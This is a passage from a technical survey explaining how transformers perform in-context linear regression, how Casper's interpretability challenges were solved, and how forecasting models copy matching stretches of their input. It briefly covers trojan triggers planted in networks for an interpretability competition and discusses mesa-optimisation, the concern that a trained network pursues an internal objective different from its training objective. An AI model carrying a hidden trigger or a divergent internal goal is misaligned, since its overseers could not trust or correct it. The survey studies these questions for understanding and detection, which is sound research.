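The strict version of the method allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value, which would rule out nearly every swap when the score is continuous. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn relaxed this requirement and tried tolerances from 0.01 to 10 per cent. With all the swaps in place, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same at tolerances up to 1 per cent. The figure fell below 93 per cent only at higher tolerances.

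Two unrelated sets of labels would agree about half the time, so this is a strong result. When Redwood Research tested a detailed explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the scrubbed network kept only 72 per cent of its performance, although that figure measures prediction error and is not directly comparable. About 6 per cent of the labels changed here, whereas none would have if the hypothesis were complete, so the neurons also carry some information that it leaves out.

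The tests also cover only the layer of 200 neurons. They show that the network's last steps correspond to a template match followed by a band test, but not how the convolutional layers compute the match. They could not have shown that Casper used L1 distance either, because causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two quantities that almost always rise and fall together.

### A simple rule that somebody put there

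Casper generated the labels with a simple rule, so there was bound to be a simple rule to find. The case is therefore no evidence about how often networks trained on ordinary data reduce to something so simple.

But a simple rule behind the labels does not guarantee a simple mechanism in the network. In Casper's second challenge, a small transformer reached 97 per cent accuracy on labels set by another made-up rule, yet it seemed to fill in labels from nearby examples instead of following the rule. The image classifier could have been similarly messy, with hundreds of neurons that each covered a few kinds of image.

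Casper calls the first challenge a clear win partly because the network developed a coherent solution that people could explain, although nobody had selected it for being explainable. He also argues that earlier successes often came from researchers who picked networks and tasks that suited their methods, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to work on a problem someone else had set. Several other people tried one or both challenges and got stuck.

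The hint is a more serious weakness. It revealed the exact template, and one person used it to find the labelling rule just by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs. Casper regrets including it, though he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded anyway. The visualisations partly support this, since they showed the "1" shapes without the hint. However, the final formula uses the hint image itself, and a blurry visualisation might not have produced such a close match. The hint matters less for the ablations and causal scrubbing, which test the explanation regardless of how the researchers found it.

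Casper describes both challenges as "completely toy", and larger image networks are often less tidy. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in one of them that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Casper's next competition used larger networks in which the organisers had planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen mistake. In an earlier benchmark, people using the best method picked the right trigger from eight options only 49 per cent of the time. The competition entries set a new record, but *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, 2024) reports that helping people to diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult.

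## How one attention layer carries out a step of linear regression

Casper's image classifier had to learn one fixed rule, whereas a transformer doing in-context learning has to work out a new rule from each input. Linear regression is a convenient test of this ability because researchers can compare the network's answer with the best possible one, which is known.

### A transformer trained on millions of small regressions

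Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed the experiment that much of the later work builds on. For each training sequence, they drew a hidden list of 20 weights $w$ and a series of inputs, each a list of 20 numbers, all from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The answer to each input was the weighted sum $y_i = w^\top x_i$, without noise. The transformer received

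$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_q$$

and had to predict the answer for the query $x_q$. The next sequence used new weights.

The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, but was not trained on text. Training ran for 500,000 steps on 64 sequences at a time, for a total of 32 million sequences, each with a different rule.

Without noise, 20 examples are enough to solve for 20 weights, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. The network came close, with a squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With fewer than 20 examples, many lists of weights fit the data perfectly. Least squares gives the smallest such list, and the network's predictions were close to the ones that list produces. Averaging the answers of the three nearest neighbours did far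 worse.

The network could not have done this by memorizing rules from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training rules would give an error of about 0.2 on a new problem.

The network was also tested on data unlike its training data. In one test, each of the 20 numbers had the same sign in every example, while the query had its own random signs and so was rarely close to any example. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, which is strong evidence against a nearest-neighbour search. In another test, noise was added to the answers. With noisy data, the error of plain least squares peaks when the number of examples is about the same as the number of weights, then falls with more examples. The network's error followed the same pattern. This shared weakness is better evidence of least squares than shared accuracy would be, since ridge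 regression with a suitable penalty would have done better here.

The network did not match least squares on every kind of input. When the inputs were three times their usual size, its error after 40 examples was 0.58, although the change makes no difference to least squares. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network matched least squares for about ten examples and then stopped improving. The evidence therefore supports behavioural equivalence only on inputs similar to those in training. Garg and colleagues did not look inside the network to see how it made its predictions.

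### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer without the matrix inverse that a single attention step cannot compute. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For $N$ examples, the error to reduce is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

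$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If all the weights start at zero, every prediction is zero, and the term in brackets is just $-y_i$. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient then gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i$$

and the prediction for the query is

$$\hat y = w_1^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

For the three points from the first section, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5), the sum of $xy$ is 2 + 8 + 15 = 25 and the sum of $x^2$ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. This formula has no intercept, so the line must pass through the origin, and its least-squares slope is 25/14, or about 1.79. One gradient step gives a slope of $25\eta/N$, which equals the least-squares slope when $\eta/N = 1/14$.

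### The same step written as attention

The formula for $\hat y$ multiplies each stored answer by a dot product with the query and adds up the results. This is attention without the softmax, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They wrote down weights that make a single layer carry out the step. For one answer per example and starting weights of zero, the construction works as follows:

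1. Each example is a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$. The query token is $(x_q, 0)$, with a zero in place of the unknown answer.
2. The matrices that produce keys and queries keep $x$ and drop $y$: $W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$. The score between an example and the query is therefore $x_i^\top x_q$.
3. The matrix that produces values keeps $y$ and reverses its sign: $W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$. Each value is $(0, -y_i)$.
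4. With no softmax, the layer multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the products.
5. An output matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$, and the layer adds the result to the original token, as transformer layers normally do.

The query token changes from $(x_q, 0)$ to $(x_q, -\hat y)$, and a final change of sign gives the prediction. For the three points and a query of 2.6, the calculation is:

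| Example | Score with the query | Answer | Score × answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.6 | 2 | 5.2 |
| (2, 4) | 5.2 | 4 | 20.8 |
| (3, 5) | 7.8 | 5 | 39.0 |

The products add up to 65, and 65/14 is about 4.64, the height of the least-squares line at 2.6.

Because of the minus sign in the third step, the layer leaves the remaining errors in the example tokens. It updates these tokens in the same way as the query token, so each stored answer $y_j$ becomes $y_j$ minus the prediction for that example. Here the answers 2, 4 and 5 become about 0.21, 0.43 and −0.36. A second layer of the same kind could start from these errors and take another step, and explanations of deeper transformers build on this idea.

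The step size is part of the layer's weights, so it cannot change from one prompt to the next. The value 1/14 was right only because the squared inputs added up to 14. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8) lie on a line with slope 2, but the same layer would give a slope of 42/14 = 3. Training can at best find a step size that works well on average.

### Correlated inputs and preconditioning

With several inputs, one step may fail to reach the right weights, whatever its size. Suppose there are two inputs and four examples, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and the answer always equals the first input. The right weights are (1, 0). But the sum of $y_i x_i$ is (10, 8), so a single step always gives the second input a weight 80 per cent as large as the first input's. The second input gets this weight because it tends to rise and fall with the first.

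Further steps would gradually correct this. The alternative is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ before taking the step:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top A\,x_q)$$

If $A$ is the inverse of $X^\top X/N$, this is the least-squares formula, so one step is enough. For the four examples, it turns (10, 8) into exactly (1, 0). The network needs no extra components for preconditioning, because $A$ can be part of the matrices that produce the keys and queries.

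Like the step size, though, $A$ stays fixed after training. It can correct for correlations typical of the training problems but not for those that arise by chance in a particular prompt. These chance correlations weaken as the number of examples in the prompt grows, so one preconditioned step comes closer to least squares.

### Trained weights compared with constructed ones

The construction shows that a layer *can* take a gradient step. To test whether training leads to those weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without a softmax on noiseless regressions with 10 inputs and 10 examples each. They then compared it on 10,000 new problems with their constructed layer, whose $\eta$ was tuned for the best average result. The two layers made almost identical predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query.

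Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the weights. Doubling one pair of matrices and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so they first corrected for such differences in scale. The trained matrices then matched the constructed ones closely enough to see by eye. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

The trained layer and the constructed one also got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than in training. Both quickly diverged when the researchers applied the layer repeatedly, but improved steadily for 50 repetitions when the researchers scaled each update down to 75 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than the accuracy figures from Garg and colleagues because it covers the weights and the failures as well as the usual outputs, but it concerns a much smaller network.

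The construction makes the unrealistic assumption that each input shares a token with its answer. Garg and colleagues used sequences in which the two are separate tokens, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on sequences of that kind. Its accuracy matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its accuracy improved during training, the first layer's output for each token became highly sensitive to the next token. They concluded that the first layer copies each answer into the token with its input, and the second layer takes the gradient step. They could train this network only with a softmax in the first layer.

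### Proofs for a single layer

Three papers from 2023 prove some of what these experiments suggested. Each analyses one attention layer without a softmax to find which weights give the lowest average error over infinitely many random regression problems.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that every layer with the lowest possible error takes one gradient step from zero, with a step size that depends on the data distribution. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, uncorrelated and equally variable, that the hidden weights follow the same distribution, and that the answers contain noise.

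Their proof also shows why the best layer stops there. They rewrite the average error as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weights $w$ that the layer implicitly uses and the weights from ridge regression. The best layer is therefore the one whose implicit weights are closest to those of ridge regression, the best method for this noisy problem. The layer cannot match ridge regression because its implicit weights are a simple polynomial in the examples, while ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix that changes with every prompt.

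Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow correlated Gaussian inputs, with uncorrelated hidden weights and no noise. They prove that one preconditioned step achieves the lowest possible error, and they give the matrix $A$ explicitly. It is easiest to read along the principal directions of the inputs, which are uncorrelated with one another. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, then $A$ multiplies the gradient in that direction by

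$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With very many examples, this multiplier is close to $1/\lambda_i$, which undoes the correlations. With few examples, the second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller, especially in directions where the data carry less information, much as the penalty in ridge regression shrinks the weights. For two directions with variances of 1 and 0.1 and a prompt with 20 examples, the best layer's multipliers are about 0.9 and 6.3, whereas a full correction would use 1 and 10.

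Neither proof shows that training will find these weights, because training could get stuck at worse ones. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) addresses this for Gaussian inputs that may be correlated. As Mahankali and colleagues summarise the result, gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to a layer with the lowest possible error.

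Mahankali and colleagues also changed the task so that the answers came from a nonlinear rule, such as a neural network with random weights. Under their assumptions, the best layer still takes one step of *linear* regression. They suggest this is probably because the layer's design prevents it from using more complex structure in the answers. So finding that a single layer performs a linear regression step is little evidence that the data are linear.

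The theorems apply only to attention without softmax and to Gaussian inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and still found the same solution, so the result probably doesn't depend on the exact distribution. Ahn and colleagues extend their theorem to a layer that sets negative scores to zero, but only for uncorrelated inputs and with part of one weight matrix fixed at zero. For deeper networks in general, they prove only that certain multi-step solutions are points where training could stop, not that they are the best solutions.

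### Regression or a weighted sum of answers

The prediction from one step can be written in two ways:

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

The left side first computes a list of weights from the examples, then applies it to the query, as in linear regression. The right side adds up the stored answers, each multiplied by a similarity score, as in a kernel method. The two sides are equal for every input, so comparing outputs gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Attention as described above follows the order on the right and never forms the list of weights.

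An example can have a high similarity score without being close to the query. For a query of $x = 1$, the examples at 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 2 and 3, so the farthest example counts most and the one at the query itself counts least. Unlike the weights in a kernel smoother, these scores need not add up to 1, so the layer can follow a line beyond the range of the stored answers.

With other similarity scores, the layer can fit curves. Transformers normally alternate attention layers with small networks that process each token separately. If such a network first turns $x$ into a longer list of features $m(x)$, the score becomes $m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$, and a linear step on the features can fit a nonlinear rule. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, with 10 points from a different wave in each prompt. A trained attention layer on top of such a network made nearly the same predictions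 as one they had fixed to take a gradient step. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) studies the kernel version of this idea for classification with softmax attention.

In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer with one head could not match the accuracy of a gradient step. They explain this with the approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for small scores $s$. The $s$ is the score the construction needs, but the 1 adds an unwanted share of every stored answer. A second head can subtract that share. When they trained a layer with two heads, the weights showed this kind of cancellation and the accuracy improved greatly, though it still fell short of the gradient step.

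One step also cannot explain the accuracy of the 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. They compared it with the one-step formula with $\eta = 1$, which did far worse. A better step size does not close the gap. By the formula from Ahn and colleagues, the best $\eta$ for this kind of data is $N/(N + d + 1)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, this is 40/61, and the expected error is 21/61, or about 0.34. The transformer's error was 0.0006, more than 500 times smaller.

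## Which algorithm deeper transformers use for linear regression

A deep network like the 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained could take one gradient step per layer. It could instead use Newton's method, which approximates the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula and needs far fewer steps. Both methods eventually reach the least-squares answer, so it is hard to tell from the final predictions which one a network uses.

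### Which method the predictions resemble

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with several textbook methods on linear regressions with eight inputs. They measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's. They also fitted a weighted sum of the inputs to a transformer's predictions for many queries after the same examples, and compared the weights with those of each method.

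On data without noise, the squared difference between the predictions of a 16-layer transformer and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent, ridge regression and an average of the three nearest neighbours all matched the transformer less closely.

With noisy answers, the best method is ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

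where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ the variance of the hidden weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both. Each time, the penalty that best described the transformer was the one that minimises the expected error. This is better evidence than a single close match, because the theory predicts how the network's behaviour should change with the data. It may also explain why the network of Garg and colleagues behaved like plain least squares on noisy prompts, since it had trained only on data without noise.

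The closest method also changed with depth. On noiseless data, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The ridge result is odd because the data had no noise for the penalty to guard against. These networks may instead have been running an iterative method that starts at zero and stops before it finishes, which, like ridge regression, produces weights that are too small.

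Akyürek and colleagues then used probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, on networks trained on four inputs. The probes could read $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. This order fits the formula $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, but gradient descent and Newton's method also use $X^\top y$ and end at the same weights, so the probes cannot distinguish the methods. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves. Nobody changed the quantities to check that the network uses them.

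### How Newton's method differs from gradient descent

To compare the two methods, write $S$ for $X^\top X$. Gradient descent improves the weights directly:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y)$$

The iterative Newton method improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$, and computes the weights from it:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

If $M_k$ were exactly the inverse, $M_kS$ would be the identity matrix $I$. The difference $I - M_kS$ therefore measures the remaining error, and the update squares it:

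$$I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_kS)^2$$

An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. Gradient descent only multiplies the error by the same factor at every step.

For a line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5), $S$ is 14 and $X^\top y$ is 25, so the least-squares slope is 25/14, or about 1.786. Suppose both methods start with a slope of 0.25. Newton's method starts with 0.01 as its estimate of 1/14, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.01.

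| Updates | Slope from gradient descent | Slope from Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.809 |
| 4 | 0.946 | 1.626 |
| 6 | 1.164 | 1.786 |

Gradient descent would need 63 updates to get as close as Newton's method does in six. Each extra Newton iteration roughly doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

With one input, gradient descent could solve the problem in one step by using a larger step size. With several, the step size must be small enough not to overshoot in the direction in which the inputs vary most, which makes progress slow in the others. The condition number $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of $S$ divided by the smallest, measures how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the number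 for Newton's method grows only like $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

### Matching layers to steps

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in speed to test the two accounts. They trained the same 12-layer design as Garg and colleagues, again with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a separate output step for each layer, so that every layer gave its own prediction.

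For each sequence, they listed a layer's errors after one example, two examples and so on. They made the same list for gradient descent and Newton's method after every possible number of updates. The score for two lists $e_a$ and $e_b$ was the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{e_a^\top e_b}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_b\|}$$

averaged over many sequences. It equals 1 when the errors follow exactly the same pattern. Each layer's match was the number of updates with the highest score.

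Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The equivalent number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. This is consistent with the Newton result because three Newton iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by about eight. The last few layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, when the method has nearly reached the least-squares solution.

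Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a condition number of 100. The inputs varied far more in half of the directions than in the other half, and the directions changed with every sequence, so no fixed preconditioning matrix could correct for this. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do the same, so the transformer's twelve layers could not each have been taking one ordinary gradient step.

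The evidence for Newton's method specifically is weaker. The layers matched the steps of BFGS, another fast method, just as regularly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also mention that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges about as fast.

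Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. With 12 layers, their construction would run only four iterations, but the trained network matched 21, so it must work in some other way. The layer-by-layer comparison is also behavioural, so it shows which prediction one can extract from a layer, but not that the next layer starts from that prediction and improves it.

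The fast convergence depends on the model as well as the task. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had much larger errors after the same training. Its predictions fitted recent examples better than early ones and did not improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's limited memory makes it learn from examples roughly one at a time, while a transformer can use attention to revisit all of them.

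### How many rules the network sees in training

In all these experiments, almost every training sequence had new hidden weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew $M$ lists of weights once and trained only on those, with new inputs and noise for each sequence.

Ridge regression is not the best method for such data. The best method averages the $M$ known rules, weighted by how well each one fits the examples in the prompt:

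$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

This is the Bayesian answer if one assumes the rule must be one of the $M$ in training. It has the same form as a kernel smoother, but averages over memorized rules instead of stored examples.

For example, suppose the only slopes in training were 1 and 2, and the noise has a variance of 1. On the same three points, the slope of 2 gets about 98 per cent of the weight, so the weighted average is about 1.98. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 25/15, or about 1.67. Even if the points in the prompt followed a slope of 3, the weighted average could not exceed 2.

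When trained on up to about 64 rules, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the lookup and did badly on new rules. As the number of training rules grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. With 32,768 rules, it did about as well as ridge regression even on rules far from any it had seen.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding rules, so the network saw each rule more often, which should have helped it memorise them. With 16,384 rules or fewer, the extra sequences made the network behave more like the lookup, at least on the training rules. With 32,768 or more, they made it behave more like ridge regression, although the lookup would have given a lower training error. Even the shortest runs with 32,768 rules showed the network each rule about 3,900 times.

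The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules for eight inputs, and roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled. A smaller network had a lower threshold, so capacity for memorising rules probably matters. But the larger network also did better on new rules than a version of the lookup that blurred the remembered rules by the best possible amount, so imprecise memory alone doesn't explain the change.

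Below the threshold, the smaller networks also changed algorithm during training, moving first towards ridge regression and then away from it, towards the lookup. The time before this reversal grew with the number of rules $M$, roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many rules nearly doubled it. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about such a network's algorithm depending on when in training they examined it.

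### Prompts designed to break the match

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, tested the match by choosing a wrong answer for the query and altering a few examples in the prompt until the model gave that answer. If two models use the same algorithm, a prompt altered to make one give a wrong answer should make the other give the same wrong answer.

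A single gradient step predicts a weighted sum of the stored answers, so changing one answer by the right amount can produce any prediction. The same is true of least squares. To manipulate an eight-layer transformer's prediction, however, Anwar and colleagues generally had to alter several answers, although altering a single input was enough.

Prompts designed to make a single gradient step predict a target value made deeper transformers much less accurate, but did not make them predict that value. This is evidence against deeper transformers using a single gradient step, but it doesn't test whether they use Newton's method or many gradient steps.

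Least squares is a more serious candidate, but the results were mixed. When Anwar and colleagues altered prompts to make least squares predict a chosen wrong answer, some of the transformers made similar predictions and others did not. When they altered prompts to make the transformers predict a chosen wrong answer, least squares gave very different answers. In both cases, the disagreement grew as the chosen answer moved further from the correct one.

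Networks with the same design and training also behaved differently from one another. Anwar and colleagues trained several that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. A prompt that fooled one network usually fooled the others when they had three or six layers, but often did not when they had more.

The larger networks may have learned different algorithms or slightly different approximations to the same one. An attack search looks for inputs on which a particular network goes wrong, so it is likely to find errors specific to that network. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they did not examine the networks' internal steps.

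Transformers trained on prompts with three altered examples each became much harder to fool, even with seven altered examples in a prompt. The same architecture can therefore learn to resist bad examples in a way that least squares does not. Whether a transformer behaves like least squares depends on its training data as well as its design.

### Unfamiliar functions and curves

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained the 12-layer design on more than one kind of function. In one mixture, the function depended on all 20 inputs in half the prompts and on only two in the other half. When only two inputs matter, a method that exploits this needs fewer examples than least squares. The network did about as well on each kind of prompt as a network trained on that kind alone. When about four inputs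 mattered, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks.

The specialised networks were much less flexible. A network trained only on rules with two relevant inputs did poorly on rules where all 20 inputs mattered, although both kinds of rule are linear. A general least-squares program would have handled both kinds.

Another network was trained on a mixture of straight lines and waves, each with a single input. It could fit a line or a wave from a few examples. When the examples came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions became erratic unless one of the two clearly dominated. A network trained only on lines drew roughly the line of best fit through the same points.

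The network seems to have learned to recognise two families of functions, lines and waves, and fit a member of one of them. A regression with both among its features could instead fit the sum of a line and a wave by giving each a weight. The network also failed on waves with frequencies much higher or lower than those common in training.

*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows by construction that a transformer could in principle run the more general kind of regression. In the construction, the early layers turn each input into a list of its powers, $v(x) = (1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d)$. A final attention layer without a softmax then takes one preconditioned gradient step on these powers. The preconditioning matrix is the inverse of the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$ over the input distribution. As the number of examples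 grows, the prediction approaches that of the best-fitting polynomial. Hsu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the construction does not show what ordinary training produces.

### Whether language models do the same

The transformers described so far were trained only on made-up functions. Language models are trained on ordinary text, but they can also learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two claims about this ability. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent. The second is that any transformer trained on ordinary text does the equivalent of gradient descent whenever it learns from a prompt. They argue that the constructions and regression experiments support only the first claim.

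One of their arguments against the second claim is that real models' key and query matrices are much less sparse than those of the one-layer construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the construction's matrices would be zero. LLaMA-7B's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But this is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Mixing the coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that does the same calculation.

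Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on the order of the examples. A gradient step on a batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order. This rules out exact equivalence to batch gradient descent, but not a rough approximation. Transformers trained on regressions also read their examples in order, and they can still come very close to least squares.

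Shen and colleagues also compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with using gradient descent to retrain all or part of the model on such examples. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, which is evidence against treating a prompt as a form of retraining. The result leaves open whether a language model fits a much smaller regression in its activations.

Han and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, suggest an algorithm closer to nearest neighbours. In their proposal, transformers perform Bayesian inference on the prompt, which amounts to kernel regression when there are many examples. The network would then predict a weighted average of the answers in the prompt, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. Queries far from the examples would be a good way to distinguish this from a linear fit.

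An undated blog post, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, offers weak evidence for a nearest-neighbour interpretation. It reports testing the language model Llama-3-8B on 100 prompts, each with 25 examples of a nonlinear formula. On about half of the prompts, the model's error was 20 to 30 per cent lower than the best conventional method's, and on the rest it was within about 10 per cent of kNN's. However, dividing the prompts by result guarantees that one group looks good, and elsewhere the post describes the model as clearly worse on the second group. Similar errors also would not show that the model and kNN made similar predictions.

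### A network that runs an optimiser

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimisation* for cases where a trained network itself runs an optimiser, as a transformer would if it fitted temporary weights to the examples in each prompt. They mainly worried that the network's internal objective might differ from the one used to train it.

Anwar and colleagues describe the match between trained and constructed single-layer weights as a sign of mesa-optimisation. Fu and colleagues report that von Oswald and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that transformers have a strong bias towards learning gradient-based optimisation. The layer-matching results complicate this claim, because ordinary gradient descent is too slow to explain the deeper networks. These results fit better with a broader claim that transformers can learn some iterative procedure for solving regressions.

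Even this is much weaker than finding a network that pursues goals. The network minimises the squared error on a few examples in its prompt and uses the resulting weights only for that prompt. It makes predictions and does not choose actions to bring about an outcome in the world.

The calculation also doesn't have to involve search. Newton's method repeats a fixed formula without comparing candidate answers, and a single gradient step is a weighted sum. Solving this optimisation problem is not evidence of goals, since a spreadsheet also solves it when it draws a line of best fit.

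According to the blog post, good nonlinear predictions strongly suggest internal optimisation, because nonlinear regression usually requires an iterative search. The construction by Hsu and colleagues is a counterexample, since it fits curves with fixed features and a single linear step.

The experiments by Raventós and colleagues come closest to Hubinger's concern. Above their threshold, training produced a network that behaved like ridge regression, even though the lookup would have achieved a lower training error. But this was a difference in how the network generalised, and it made the network better at new problems. To show that a network has a goal, an experiment would have to show it working towards the same outcome in different situations and finding another way when the usual one is blocked. None of these regression experiments tests for that.

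## Time-series models that copy the nearest match in their input

Unlike the transformers in the regression experiments, forecasting models train mostly on real measurements, such as traffic, weather and electricity use. They then predict how a series they have never seen will continue. At least one of them often does this by finding an earlier part of the series that resembles the most recent part and repeating what came next, without fitting a line or a curve.

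### Induction heads

Language models can copy in much the same way. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts the token that followed it, "Lovelace". Typically, one attention layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Lovelace" carries a record of "Ada". A later layer then uses the current "Ada" as a query, finds the token with the matching record and copies that token to the output. Because the circuit copies from earlier in the text, it can complete a name the model did not learn in training.

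In 2024, Zhang and Gilpin noticed that Chronos, a forecasting transformer, often seemed to copy from its input (its context). In *Context Parroting* (2026), they turn this strategy into a forecasting method that needs no training, and suggest that several induction heads together could carry it out. They explain that induction heads form in simple transformers during training, and that some researchers suspect these heads account for much of in-context learning.

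### Parroting as nearest neighbours

For a series of $L$ values, context parroting works as follows:

1. Take the last $D$ values as the query.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from the query to every stretch of $D$ values that ends before the query begins.
3. Find the closest stretch and copy everything that came after it, up to the end of the series.
4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied block.

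If the closest stretch ends at position $s$, the first part of the forecast is

$$\hat x_{L+1},\dots,\hat x_{2L-s} = x_{s+1},\dots,x_L$$

For the series 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 2.1, 5.1 with $D = 2$, the query is (2.1, 5.1), and the closest earlier stretch is (2, 5), at a distance of 0.14. The forecast is therefore the five numbers that followed that stretch, 3, 1, 4, 2.1, 5.1, and then the same five again.

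Copying the nearest match is kNN with $k = 1$, where the stored examples are stretches of the series and their answers are the values that followed. Zhang and Gilpin also derive it as a kernel smoother whose bandwidth shrinks to zero, which links it to attention. Older forecasting methods use more neighbours. Simplex projection, from 1990, averages the continuations of several matches, and a 1987 method by Farmer and Sidorowich fits a local linear regression to them.

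Copying makes sense for a deterministic system, in which the present state determines the future. A single value of one measured variable usually doesn't identify the whole state, but a theorem by Takens shows that a long enough stretch of values does, under mild conditions. Two similar stretches therefore come from similar states, which evolve similarly for a while.

In a chaotic system, that while is short. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate at which a small gap $d$ between two nearby states grows:

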